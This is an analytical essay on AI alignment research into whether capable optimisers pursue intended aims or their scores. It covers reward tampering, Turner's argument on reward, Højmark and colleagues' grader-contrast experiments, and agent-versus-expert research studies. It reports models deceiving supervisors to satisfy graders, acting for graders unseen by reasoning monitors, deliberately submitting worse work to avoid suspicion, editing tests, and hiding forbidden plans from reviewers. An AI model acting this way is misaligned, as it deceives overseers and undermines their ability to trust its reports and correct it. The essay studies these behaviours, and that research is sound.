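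Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard had already argued about a similar case. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depended on a network trained to recognise smiling faces. The AI filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a system able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky thought this objection assumed a ghost in the machine, a separate mind that reads the code and corrects the programmer's mistakes. Loosemore answers that no ghost is needed, because programmers could add code that checks each plan with them. Yudkowsky had considered this too, and worried that the machine might best satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains to approve. Loosemore finds it odd that a system required to ask before acting would rewire them before asking.

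Loosemore's main target is what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that a machine would never doubt a conclusion it had reached. He argues that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that a plan conflicted with their intentions, it should suspect an error in its own reasoning. The disaster stories depend on the machine replying that it doesn't care. Loosemore associates this rigidity with designs that combine explicit logic with a utility function. He expects systems that balance many weak constraints, as he thinks human minds do, to be much less brittle. He even predicts that a machine with the rigid design would notice the contradiction and modify itself to be safe.

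Loosemore's opponents hold that the machine might understand its programmers and still not care. Its understanding belongs to its model of the world, while its choices depend on what it values. Programmers have to supply those values before the machine is intelligent enough to help, so they can't use its later understanding to write its original goal. They could instruct it to adopt people's true values once it understands them, but writing an instruction that correctly identified those values would already solve the problem they hoped to hand over to the machine.

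The two sides disagree about what the programmers' protest is evidence about. If the factory agent aims to do what the manager wants, an objection to selling the reserve is directly relevant to that aim, and ignoring it would be a failure of reasoning, as Loosemore says. But an agent that aims only to raise output can recognise that its reasoning is fallible, as Loosemore wants, and still sell the reserve. His argument makes it implausible that a very capable agent aiming at T would grossly misread T, but it gives no reason to think the agent aims at T.

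Both sides were mostly thinking of goals that programmers write by hand. Developers now train language models on scores, some of which come from another model that judges answers against written principles. Training then uses a model's understanding of what people mean, which is close to what Loosemore wanted. But the trained model could still be pursuing either the principles or the judge's approval.

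### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a reason to expect an advanced agent to pursue its score. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes their thought experiment, in which a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The box is always right. Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that this assumption deliberately sets aside the problem of flawed reports about how good the world is.

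The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Unless the agent already has a firm belief about which number determines the reward, it should treat both explanations as plausible. It can test them by putting paper with a different number on it between the camera and the box. The reward will then match the number on the paper, and from that point the agent will try to maximise the number the camera sees.

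The test can be worthwhile even if the agent gives the camera explanation a low probability. Suppose the box shows 0.7 every day and that probability is 1%. Running the test reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, once. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can then collect 1 a day instead of 0.7 for the next 1,000 days. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3, thirty times the reward lost by testing. An agent that maximised only the current day's reward would expect to gain 0.003, so it would not run the test.

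After a successful test, the agent acts to keep a 1 in the camera's view for ever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce that risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for every available source of energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people without enough energy to survive.

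The argument depends on several assumptions, and each could fail.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent plans over the long term to maximise its reward | It may have other aims, or value only immediate reward, and gain little from the test |
| It has no strong prior belief about where reward comes from | It may go on treating the box as the source |
| It tests plausible explanations when a test risks little reward | It may never find out about the camera |
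| It can interfere with its own feedback | It has nothing to exploit |
| It can gain great power and defeat people in a contest | It may tamper, but people can stop it |

Cohen and Hutter present these assumptions as plausible and suggest that researchers try to design advanced agents that violate them. Hear This Idea lists several candidate designs, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that avoid risk and agents that imitate people. The interviewer asks why designers can't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answers that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Language models weaken this answer because they act on sentences, but developers still use scores to shape how models respond to them.

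Another proposal changes how the agent evaluates its plans. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend current-RF optimisation, in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function (RF). It therefore gains nothing by replacing that function with one that is easier to satisfy. This doesn't obviously help with the box and the camera, because covering the lens changes only the information that reaches the reward function. An agent whose current function scored the camera's reading would still favour covering the lens.

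### Does training on reward produce a desire for reward?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the first assumption in the table, arguing that earning a lot of reward in training doesn't make an agent a reward optimiser. It calls an agent a reward optimiser if the agent gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent that has earned reward for eating pizza would meet the second condition if it reliably preferred the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward.

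The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple policy-gradient method, in which training changes the policy's parameters θ after each action a in a situation s:

θ ← θ + ηR ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is again the step size. A large R makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward determines how much the policy changes, but the policy doesn't need to receive R as an input or represent it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the action, which might be a liking for pizza, a habit of walking towards the oven, or a wish for reward.

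Turner added a note in 2023 restricting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of the world. Cohen and his colleagues consider an agent that does plan and chooses actions because it predicts they will bring reward. Such an agent pursues reward by construction, so the two arguments are compatible.

It is less clear which argument describes a large language model. Developers often train these models with policy-gradient methods, which fits Turner's case. But a language model's training data includes a great deal about graders, tests and AI training, so the model can reason about its reward even if it never receives that reward as input. If that reasoning raises its score, training will strengthen it along with everything else that helped. Turner's argument shows that this need not happen, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

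### Reasoning about graders, spoken and unspoken

Some models reason about their graders without special prompting. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript, picked as a striking example, in which the user asks for an odd number but information attached to the prompt reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of o3, decides to disregard the user and satisfy the grader. Across tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

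In at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted for the grader without mentioning it, so a monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed those cases. The tests were meant to provoke this behaviour, so the rates aren't estimates of how often it happens in ordinary use. The checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training, unlike the models that companies release.

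Højmark and colleagues summarise similar observations from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes about its models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. Monitoring of the same model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

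Claude Fable 5 apparently used what it knew about the grader to earn reward. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could also distinguish environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and this distinction became clearer during training.

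Agents may also try to find out how a scorer works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

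### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of its action, or mention a grader that didn't affect it. Højmark and colleagues therefore test whether a model would have behaved differently if it had believed something else about the grader. They train copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that describe the grader's preferences as established fact.

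The grader's preferences could have been stated in the prompt, but models often recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 likewise treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Many of the invented preferences are also implausible, so a model would probably not believe them if they appeared in a prompt.

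If a model learns only that the grader rewards one style of code and then adopts that style, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have inferred that users like the style too. This happened in early experiments, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

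The solution was to give the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences and then swap them. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and the leadership prefers the alternative, ¬f. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use f, the contrastive gap is

R(grader prefers f, leadership prefers ¬f) − R(grader prefers ¬f, leadership prefers f).

If f is selling the reserve, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1 for the factory agent that follows the grader, 0 − 1 = −1 for the agent that serves the manager, and 1 − 1 = 0 for the agent that simply values output. A fixed preference cancels out, so a positive gap means the model followed the grader.

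The main experiments use harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Each model is trained on about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (pieces of text), for each of the two authorities. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Højmark and colleagues also balance the documents in number, tone and structure. They compare the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law is a control, because a coding model has little reason to give it weight.

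To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version favoured. It was also mostly correct across four kinds of task, but on three of them it measured the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users was the least effective of the three, so the error may come from the trained model rather than the method.

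In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had used invented documents in a similar way, to teach a model what reward models prefer. Once trained to exploit some of a reward model's known biases, the model also exploited others that this training had not covered. This suggests a general aim of doing whatever the reward model favours, rather than a collection of separate habits. The researchers had set out to build such a model, so the result shows that a model can acquire this aim, but not that ordinary training produces it.

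### How training changed the measurements

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in its reinforcement learning. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, three coding styles and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three authorities grew during training. The gaps among those three changed little. This makes it less likely that the grader's gap grew only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened every gap.

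The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test of whether the model keeps a promise it has made. It was smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. The models may have been less inclined to please the grader there, or may have recalled the invented documents less often.

The promise test also allowed a more serious comparison, between honesty and completing the task. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

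| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in place of each percentage p, as Højmark and colleagues do to compare styles whose usual rates differ. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise by about 2, and the odds that the late checkpoint would by about 68. The choice was often explicit in the late checkpoint's reasoning. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership condemned broken promises, predicted that the grader would run the tests and fail an incomplete task, and decided to deceive the supervisor.

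The late checkpoint, however, already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made promises more salient. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

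Models that learn to cheat also become more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in favour of the grader for one coding style on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating had apparently generalised into sensitivity to what graders reward.

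This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it covers a narrow range of cases. The trend over time comes from one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Training a model on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. The gap is based only on the authorities the researchers chose to compare, so some other influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might matter more than the grader.

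### When models do what was intended

The same experiments also contain evidence that models do not always pursue what is scored. On the tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints took no grader-targeted final action in about 60% of transcripts. Before its training in cheating, Kimi K2.5 showed no gap between grader and users on the coding style described above. Claude Opus 4.5 handled the flight booking in a way that failed Anthropic's test but served the customer better.

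None of these results shows that a model was pursuing the intended aim. The o3 checkpoints may not have noticed the grader, or may have misjudged what it rewarded, and Opus 4.5 may not have known how the test would score its solution. Kimi K2.5 was given documents about the grader of another company, OpenAI, which it has less reason to care about. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their training recipe many times before it worked, and they warn that a result of zero on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

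Further training can shift whom a model follows. After a fairly small amount of training to please users, gpt-oss-120b favoured them more than the original model did, though it still slightly favoured the grader on most kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues think more varied data would have moved it further. But training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what its graders reward in particular settings. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers trained models not to scheme, and the improvement carried over to new situations significantly less well when the models were more aware of their graders.

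Instructions can also help. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise. The model can then cheat without disobeying anyone, so training does less to teach it that reward and its instructions conflict. This partly prevents the bad behaviour from spreading to other situations, although Højmark and colleagues cite work in which undesirable behaviour still generalised. Stating the user's wishes in a test is less informative, since a model may comply only because it assumes graders reward compliance, as one model described above did.

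A better grader would also improve a reward-seeker's behaviour, as the drop from 87% to 9% shows. A factory agent that follows the grader will keep the reserve if the scoring program gives the reserve a weight of 3. But it keeps the reserve only for the score. If the agent came to believe that scoring had stopped, or that the program again counted only output, it would lose its reason to keep the reserve, however well it understood why the manager wanted one.

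## Could a highly capable optimiser act like a well-informed human expert?

A manager who tells an experienced engineer to raise a factory's output doesn't have to add that the machines still need servicing. The engineer knows that neglected machines break down and that the manager wants the factory to still work next year, so she keeps up the maintenance. The claim is that a highly capable optimiser would interpret the instruction the same way.

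The claim has three readings, which can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the engineer services one machine every four weeks because that is how she learned to do it. If someone explained the wear records to her, she would agree that six weeks is enough. A new mounting would extend the interval to 12 weeks, but the argument for it depends on a vibration analysis that she couldn't follow.

| Reading | What the optimiser does | Result | What it has to know |
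|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What the engineer would do | Service every 4 weeks | How she behaves |
| Approval | What she would approve after careful thought | Service every 6 weeks | How she would judge a proposal |
| Purpose | What best serves the aim behind her work | New mounting, service every 12 weeks | What the maintenance is for, and which of her habits are mistakes |

The purpose reading has the most potential but is the hardest to check, because a 12-week interval might look exactly like neglect to the engineer.

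### What an expert draws on

"Raise output" resembles an incomplete contract. Economists usually give three reasons why contracts have gaps: the parties may not foresee a situation, may find a rule too costly to write, or may know that no outsider could verify whether anyone had followed it. Any of these could explain why the manager didn't mention maintenance. He may not have thought of it, may have considered it too obvious to spell out, or may know that no inspector can tell a careful service from a hasty one.

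Shared background knowledge fills many of the gaps left by oversight or brevity. When a contract is missing a term, English courts have traditionally asked whether both parties would have answered "of course" if a bystander had suggested it during negotiations. A term requiring maintenance would easily pass that test. A language model has read many manuals and accident reports, so it too could probably apply the test to maintenance.

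The engineer may also know why the manager chose this target. Putting off a service until Monday makes sense if a large order is due on Friday, but not if the manager wants to show a lender that the factory can sustain a higher rate. General knowledge about factories doesn't reveal which reason applies, and perhaps nobody wrote it down. The engineer can ask the manager, and she has a fair idea of which questions are worth his time.

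When nobody can verify the work, knowledge isn't enough to ensure that an expert does it well. The engineer also has a reason to, because she will still be there when the machine breaks and her reputation depends on whether it works. How her firm pays her matters too, because large bonuses for the measured part of a job draw effort away from the rest. This is one reason firms pay many professionals a salary instead of a bonus per unit. IBM's programmers presumably knew that the company wanted working software, even when it paid them by the line of code. A system that training has made sensitive to its grader is more like an engineer on a bonus than one on a salary, even if it knows everything the engineer knows.

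### Why surpassing an expert is harder than imitating one

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examines a deliberately easy version of the inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem remains wide open. The theorem Armstrong helped to prove gives a formal reason for thinking so, because it shows that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their way of pursuing it.

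Imitation avoids the difficulty. A system that only has to match the table can improve by making better predictions, and Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that perform as well as experts in this way. But a perfect model of an expert does exactly what the expert does. To do better, the system needs a model of human error that determines which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. He therefore considers the error model the central part of the problem.

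Suppose the engineer stops the production line for the last hour of every 40-hour week, which reduces output by 2.5%. She may value the time this gives her apprentices to practise more than the lost output. Or a predecessor may have introduced the stop for a machine the factory no longer owns, and nobody has questioned it since. A system that imitates her stops the line every Friday and is right under both explanations. A system that tries to improve on her should keep the stop if it is for the apprentices and cancel it if it is a leftover, but it can't work out which explanation is true by watching more Fridays.

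According to Christiano, existing error models typically assume little more than random noise in people's choices or in the observer's readings. This can work in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that describing how people fall short of rationality is no easier than describing human behaviour in full.

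*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data. In one version, the learner first saw demonstrations on tasks where it already knew the reward, so it could focus on how the demonstrator planned. Learning the systematic biases helped somewhat, but the problem was very difficult even with these demonstrations.

Imitation can still be more accurate than the expert, because it can filter out random errors. If an engineer judges a question correctly 80% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority verdict of five simulations of her is right 94% of the time. But if she is always wrong about the same fifth of questions, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

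One reply to Christiano is that people recognise many of their own mistakes when they have time to think. Someone might take a homeopathic remedy in a hurry but choose conventional medicine after reading the trials. A learner that gives more weight to the considered choice can infer that the person wanted to get well. The engineer might also cancel the Friday stop once she discovered where it came from. This reply works best when reflection leads to a stable answer, and is weaker if the answer depends on which arguments a person hears first or if people who wanted different things made the original decision together.

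### Letting the expert judge each action

Christiano has proposed an alternative called an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the agent predicts her considered judgement directly, it doesn't need to work out which of her habits are mistakes.

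Christiano expects errors in this design to do less damage than errors in a goal. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent probably becomes careless too, but it doesn't pursue a wrong objective with all its ability. The overseer can also approve changes to the agent, so a poor early design doesn't have to be permanent.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that skipping a service will wreck the machine, and believes the engineer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, skipping has an expected rating of 0.99 and servicing 0.01, so the agent skips the service. Suppose instead that she rates servicing 0.995 in either case, because it costs little, and rates skipping 1 if the machine would survive and 0 if it wouldn't. Skipping still has an expected rating of 0.99, but servicing now has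 0.995, so the agent services the machine.

An approval-directed agent acts only on ideas that look good both to it and to its overseer, which limits what it can achieve. Such an agent would find the six-week interval but would not fit the new mounting. Christiano has described an AI that justifies a particle accelerator design with physics nobody can follow. People can accept the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up everything the AI could have achieved by such methods.

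This limit also protects against an agent exploiting its reward. An interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) discusses a training method in which an overseer's approval of each step replaces the reward it might bring later. If the overseer doesn't understand how a step would help the agent exploit its reward, training gives the agent no incentive to take that step. Daniel Filan, the host, points out that tampering with a reward requires acting now to get a high score later, as in the example of the box and the camera.

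Designers could raise the limit by giving the engineer AI assistants, so that together they understood slightly more than the agent. That requires the assistants to find and explain what the agent knows. The engineer could also approve proposals she doesn't understand if similar ones have worked before. But then she is judging by results, and the agent again benefits from any action that makes the results look good, including actions that cause harm she can't see.

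### When a proposal is built to persuade

An expert's judgement may become less reliable when an optimiser selects proposals that she is likely to approve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models this with an AI that writes alignment research. In this model, the AI picks a random document from those that a human would rate highly. This still finds good documents if the errors in the human's ratings meet the conditions discussed earlier, which are that they are independent of true quality and light-tailed.

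Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objects to the assumption of independence. She argues that a sufficiently smart expert will judge an ordinary proposal accurately, but that the usual relation between a proposal's quality and the expert's opinion no longer holds if the proposal contains manipulation more skilful than any human could manage. The post acknowledges part of the problem, since more complicated plans are likely to matter more and be harder to evaluate.

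Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is worthless but gets full marks because of a blind spot in the engineer's judgment. If she reviews 100 ordinary proposals, she has only a 1% chance of meeting one. An optimiser that searches through a million proposals will find about 100. If the same search also finds ten excellent proposals that earn full marks, a proposal picked at random from those with full marks has only a 9% chance of being excellent. The engineer still judges ordinary proposals as well as before, and the search produces this result even if the optimiser doesn't intend to deceive her.

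*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a related claim, that human raters make systematic errors, which a system trained on their ratings would learn. Under the prediction reading, learning these errors counts as success, but an agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will also find the proposals whose ratings are most inflated by them.

One possible remedy is to penalise the optimiser for moving away from ordinary behaviour. The usual penalty uses KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the new model's outputs, where p and q are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an output. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty does not solve the problem when very large rating errors are too common. Suppose the original model writes a worthless plan once in a million attempts, and the expert overrates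 that plan by a million points. If the new model writes it once in a thousand attempts, the KL divergence is only about 0.006, but the average rating rises by about 1,000 even though the plans are hardly any better.

Capping the ratings at 10 removes most of that incentive, since the same change would then raise the average by at most 0.01. The penalty also has more effect, because a model that always wrote the worthless plan would have a KL divergence of 13.8. But a cap doesn't help the engineer tell a persuasive plan from a good one, and a penalty strong enough to exclude rare bad plans will also exclude rare excellent ones.

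A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested reducing the largest errors by averaging many independent evaluations, but doubted that anyone could obtain truly independent evaluations. If five engineers each had a 1% chance of missing a flaw and their errors were independent, all five would miss it once in ten billion cases. If they had all learned from the same textbook and shared its blind spot, all five might miss it once in a hundred cases.

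Some good plans are easy to check, however persuasively someone presents them. According to the post, a computer can verify a formal proof efficiently. This is the most reliable remedy discussed here, but someone must first state precisely what the proof should establish. For the factory, someone would have to define adequate maintenance, which the manager had hoped to leave to the engineer.

### Comparisons where success has a score

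Two studies from summer 2026 compared AI agents with experts on research tasks, one using measurable targets and the other a standard that nobody had fully written down. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and answering disguised harmful requests.

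Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score for each was

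(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

so raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.9 closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these figures, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve.

The agents made progress on all ten problems, and their leading methods improved results on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

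Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. But in a separate test, giving agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that the agents didn't need human help choosing a direction once they had the benchmarks.

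Chen and colleagues had already done much of the work of turning a vague aim into a target by choosing several benchmarks for each problem and inspecting examples from each by hand. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The results therefore show that the agents could satisfy a well-chosen set of proxies, but not that they could have chosen those proxies themselves.

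The study also gives a small example of what can happen to a goal that the score barely covers. To protect the models' general abilities, the evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. With the samples used, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance. An expert told to make a model more honest would probably also want to maintain its ability to follow instructions. However, some of the human ideas failed the same check, so this doesn't show that the agents were less careful than people.

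Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, none of them among the methods they reported. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. These agents evidently understood the rules well enough to look for ways round them.

### Comparisons where nobody wrote the standard down

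Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its earlier data. The agents, again built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for computing, and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as a conference submission.

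Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions stronger than the evidence supported. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

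After that, the agents gave up on ambitious ideas too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although 110 hours remained. Each agent used less than half of its model budget.

The agents had some information about the standard. They knew that reviewers would use the NeurIPS criteria, and they could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, both the AI reviewer and the human expert objected that one paper studied hand-picked traits. The AI reviews listed such fundamental faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research. So the AI reviewers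 anticipated much of the experts' criticism, but the agents did not respond to it as an expert would.

The agents failed to meet some stated requirements as well as unstated expectations. Both papers exceeded an explicit page limit, and the agents ignored instructions about how long to explore. Kirgis and colleagues did not find the agents distorting results to impress the reviewers. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, as a conscientious researcher would. They were weakest at judging what would make the research worthwhile and at finding a new approach when the first ones failed.

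Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the most promising one properly. It found a real dataset whose data had changed over time, however, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

### Blind reviews of AI-written papers

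The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Blind review avoids this bias, and AI-written papers have sometimes passed it. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at the ICLR conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The ACL conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, for its main proceedings, although people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

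Acceptance by blind reviewers is weak evidence that a system reliably meets an expert standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 poor papers would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. This is a mild version of Kosoy's problem, in which a large enough search finds the reviewers' mistakes.

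### Why the two studies came out differently

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. But the studies differed in much more than whether someone had stated the standard.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Three to five benchmark scores | A paper good enough for a leading conference |
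| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per problem | One finished paper per question |
| Feedback | A score after each method | AI reviews of drafts, with the authors' verdicts only at the end |
| Human work | Written ideas, without testing or revision | Full papers that took months |

The contrast could mean that agents are much better at reaching a stated target than at judging what an expert would consider worthwhile. It could also mean simply that they do well when they can try something every half hour and see a score. The best players of ARC-AGI-3 worked out aims that nobody had stated, but they could see from the games when they had succeeded. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no signal as reliable as that. The AI reviewers rejected nearly everything, and because both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

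Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and the median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. Even if each had a 75% chance, both would fail about 6% of the time. The detailed reviews and logs are more informative than the count, because similar faults appeared in both projects and in the run with another model. But members of the core team were already sceptical that AI would soon automate its own research, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how they interpreted the logs. The team also disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on an early idea.
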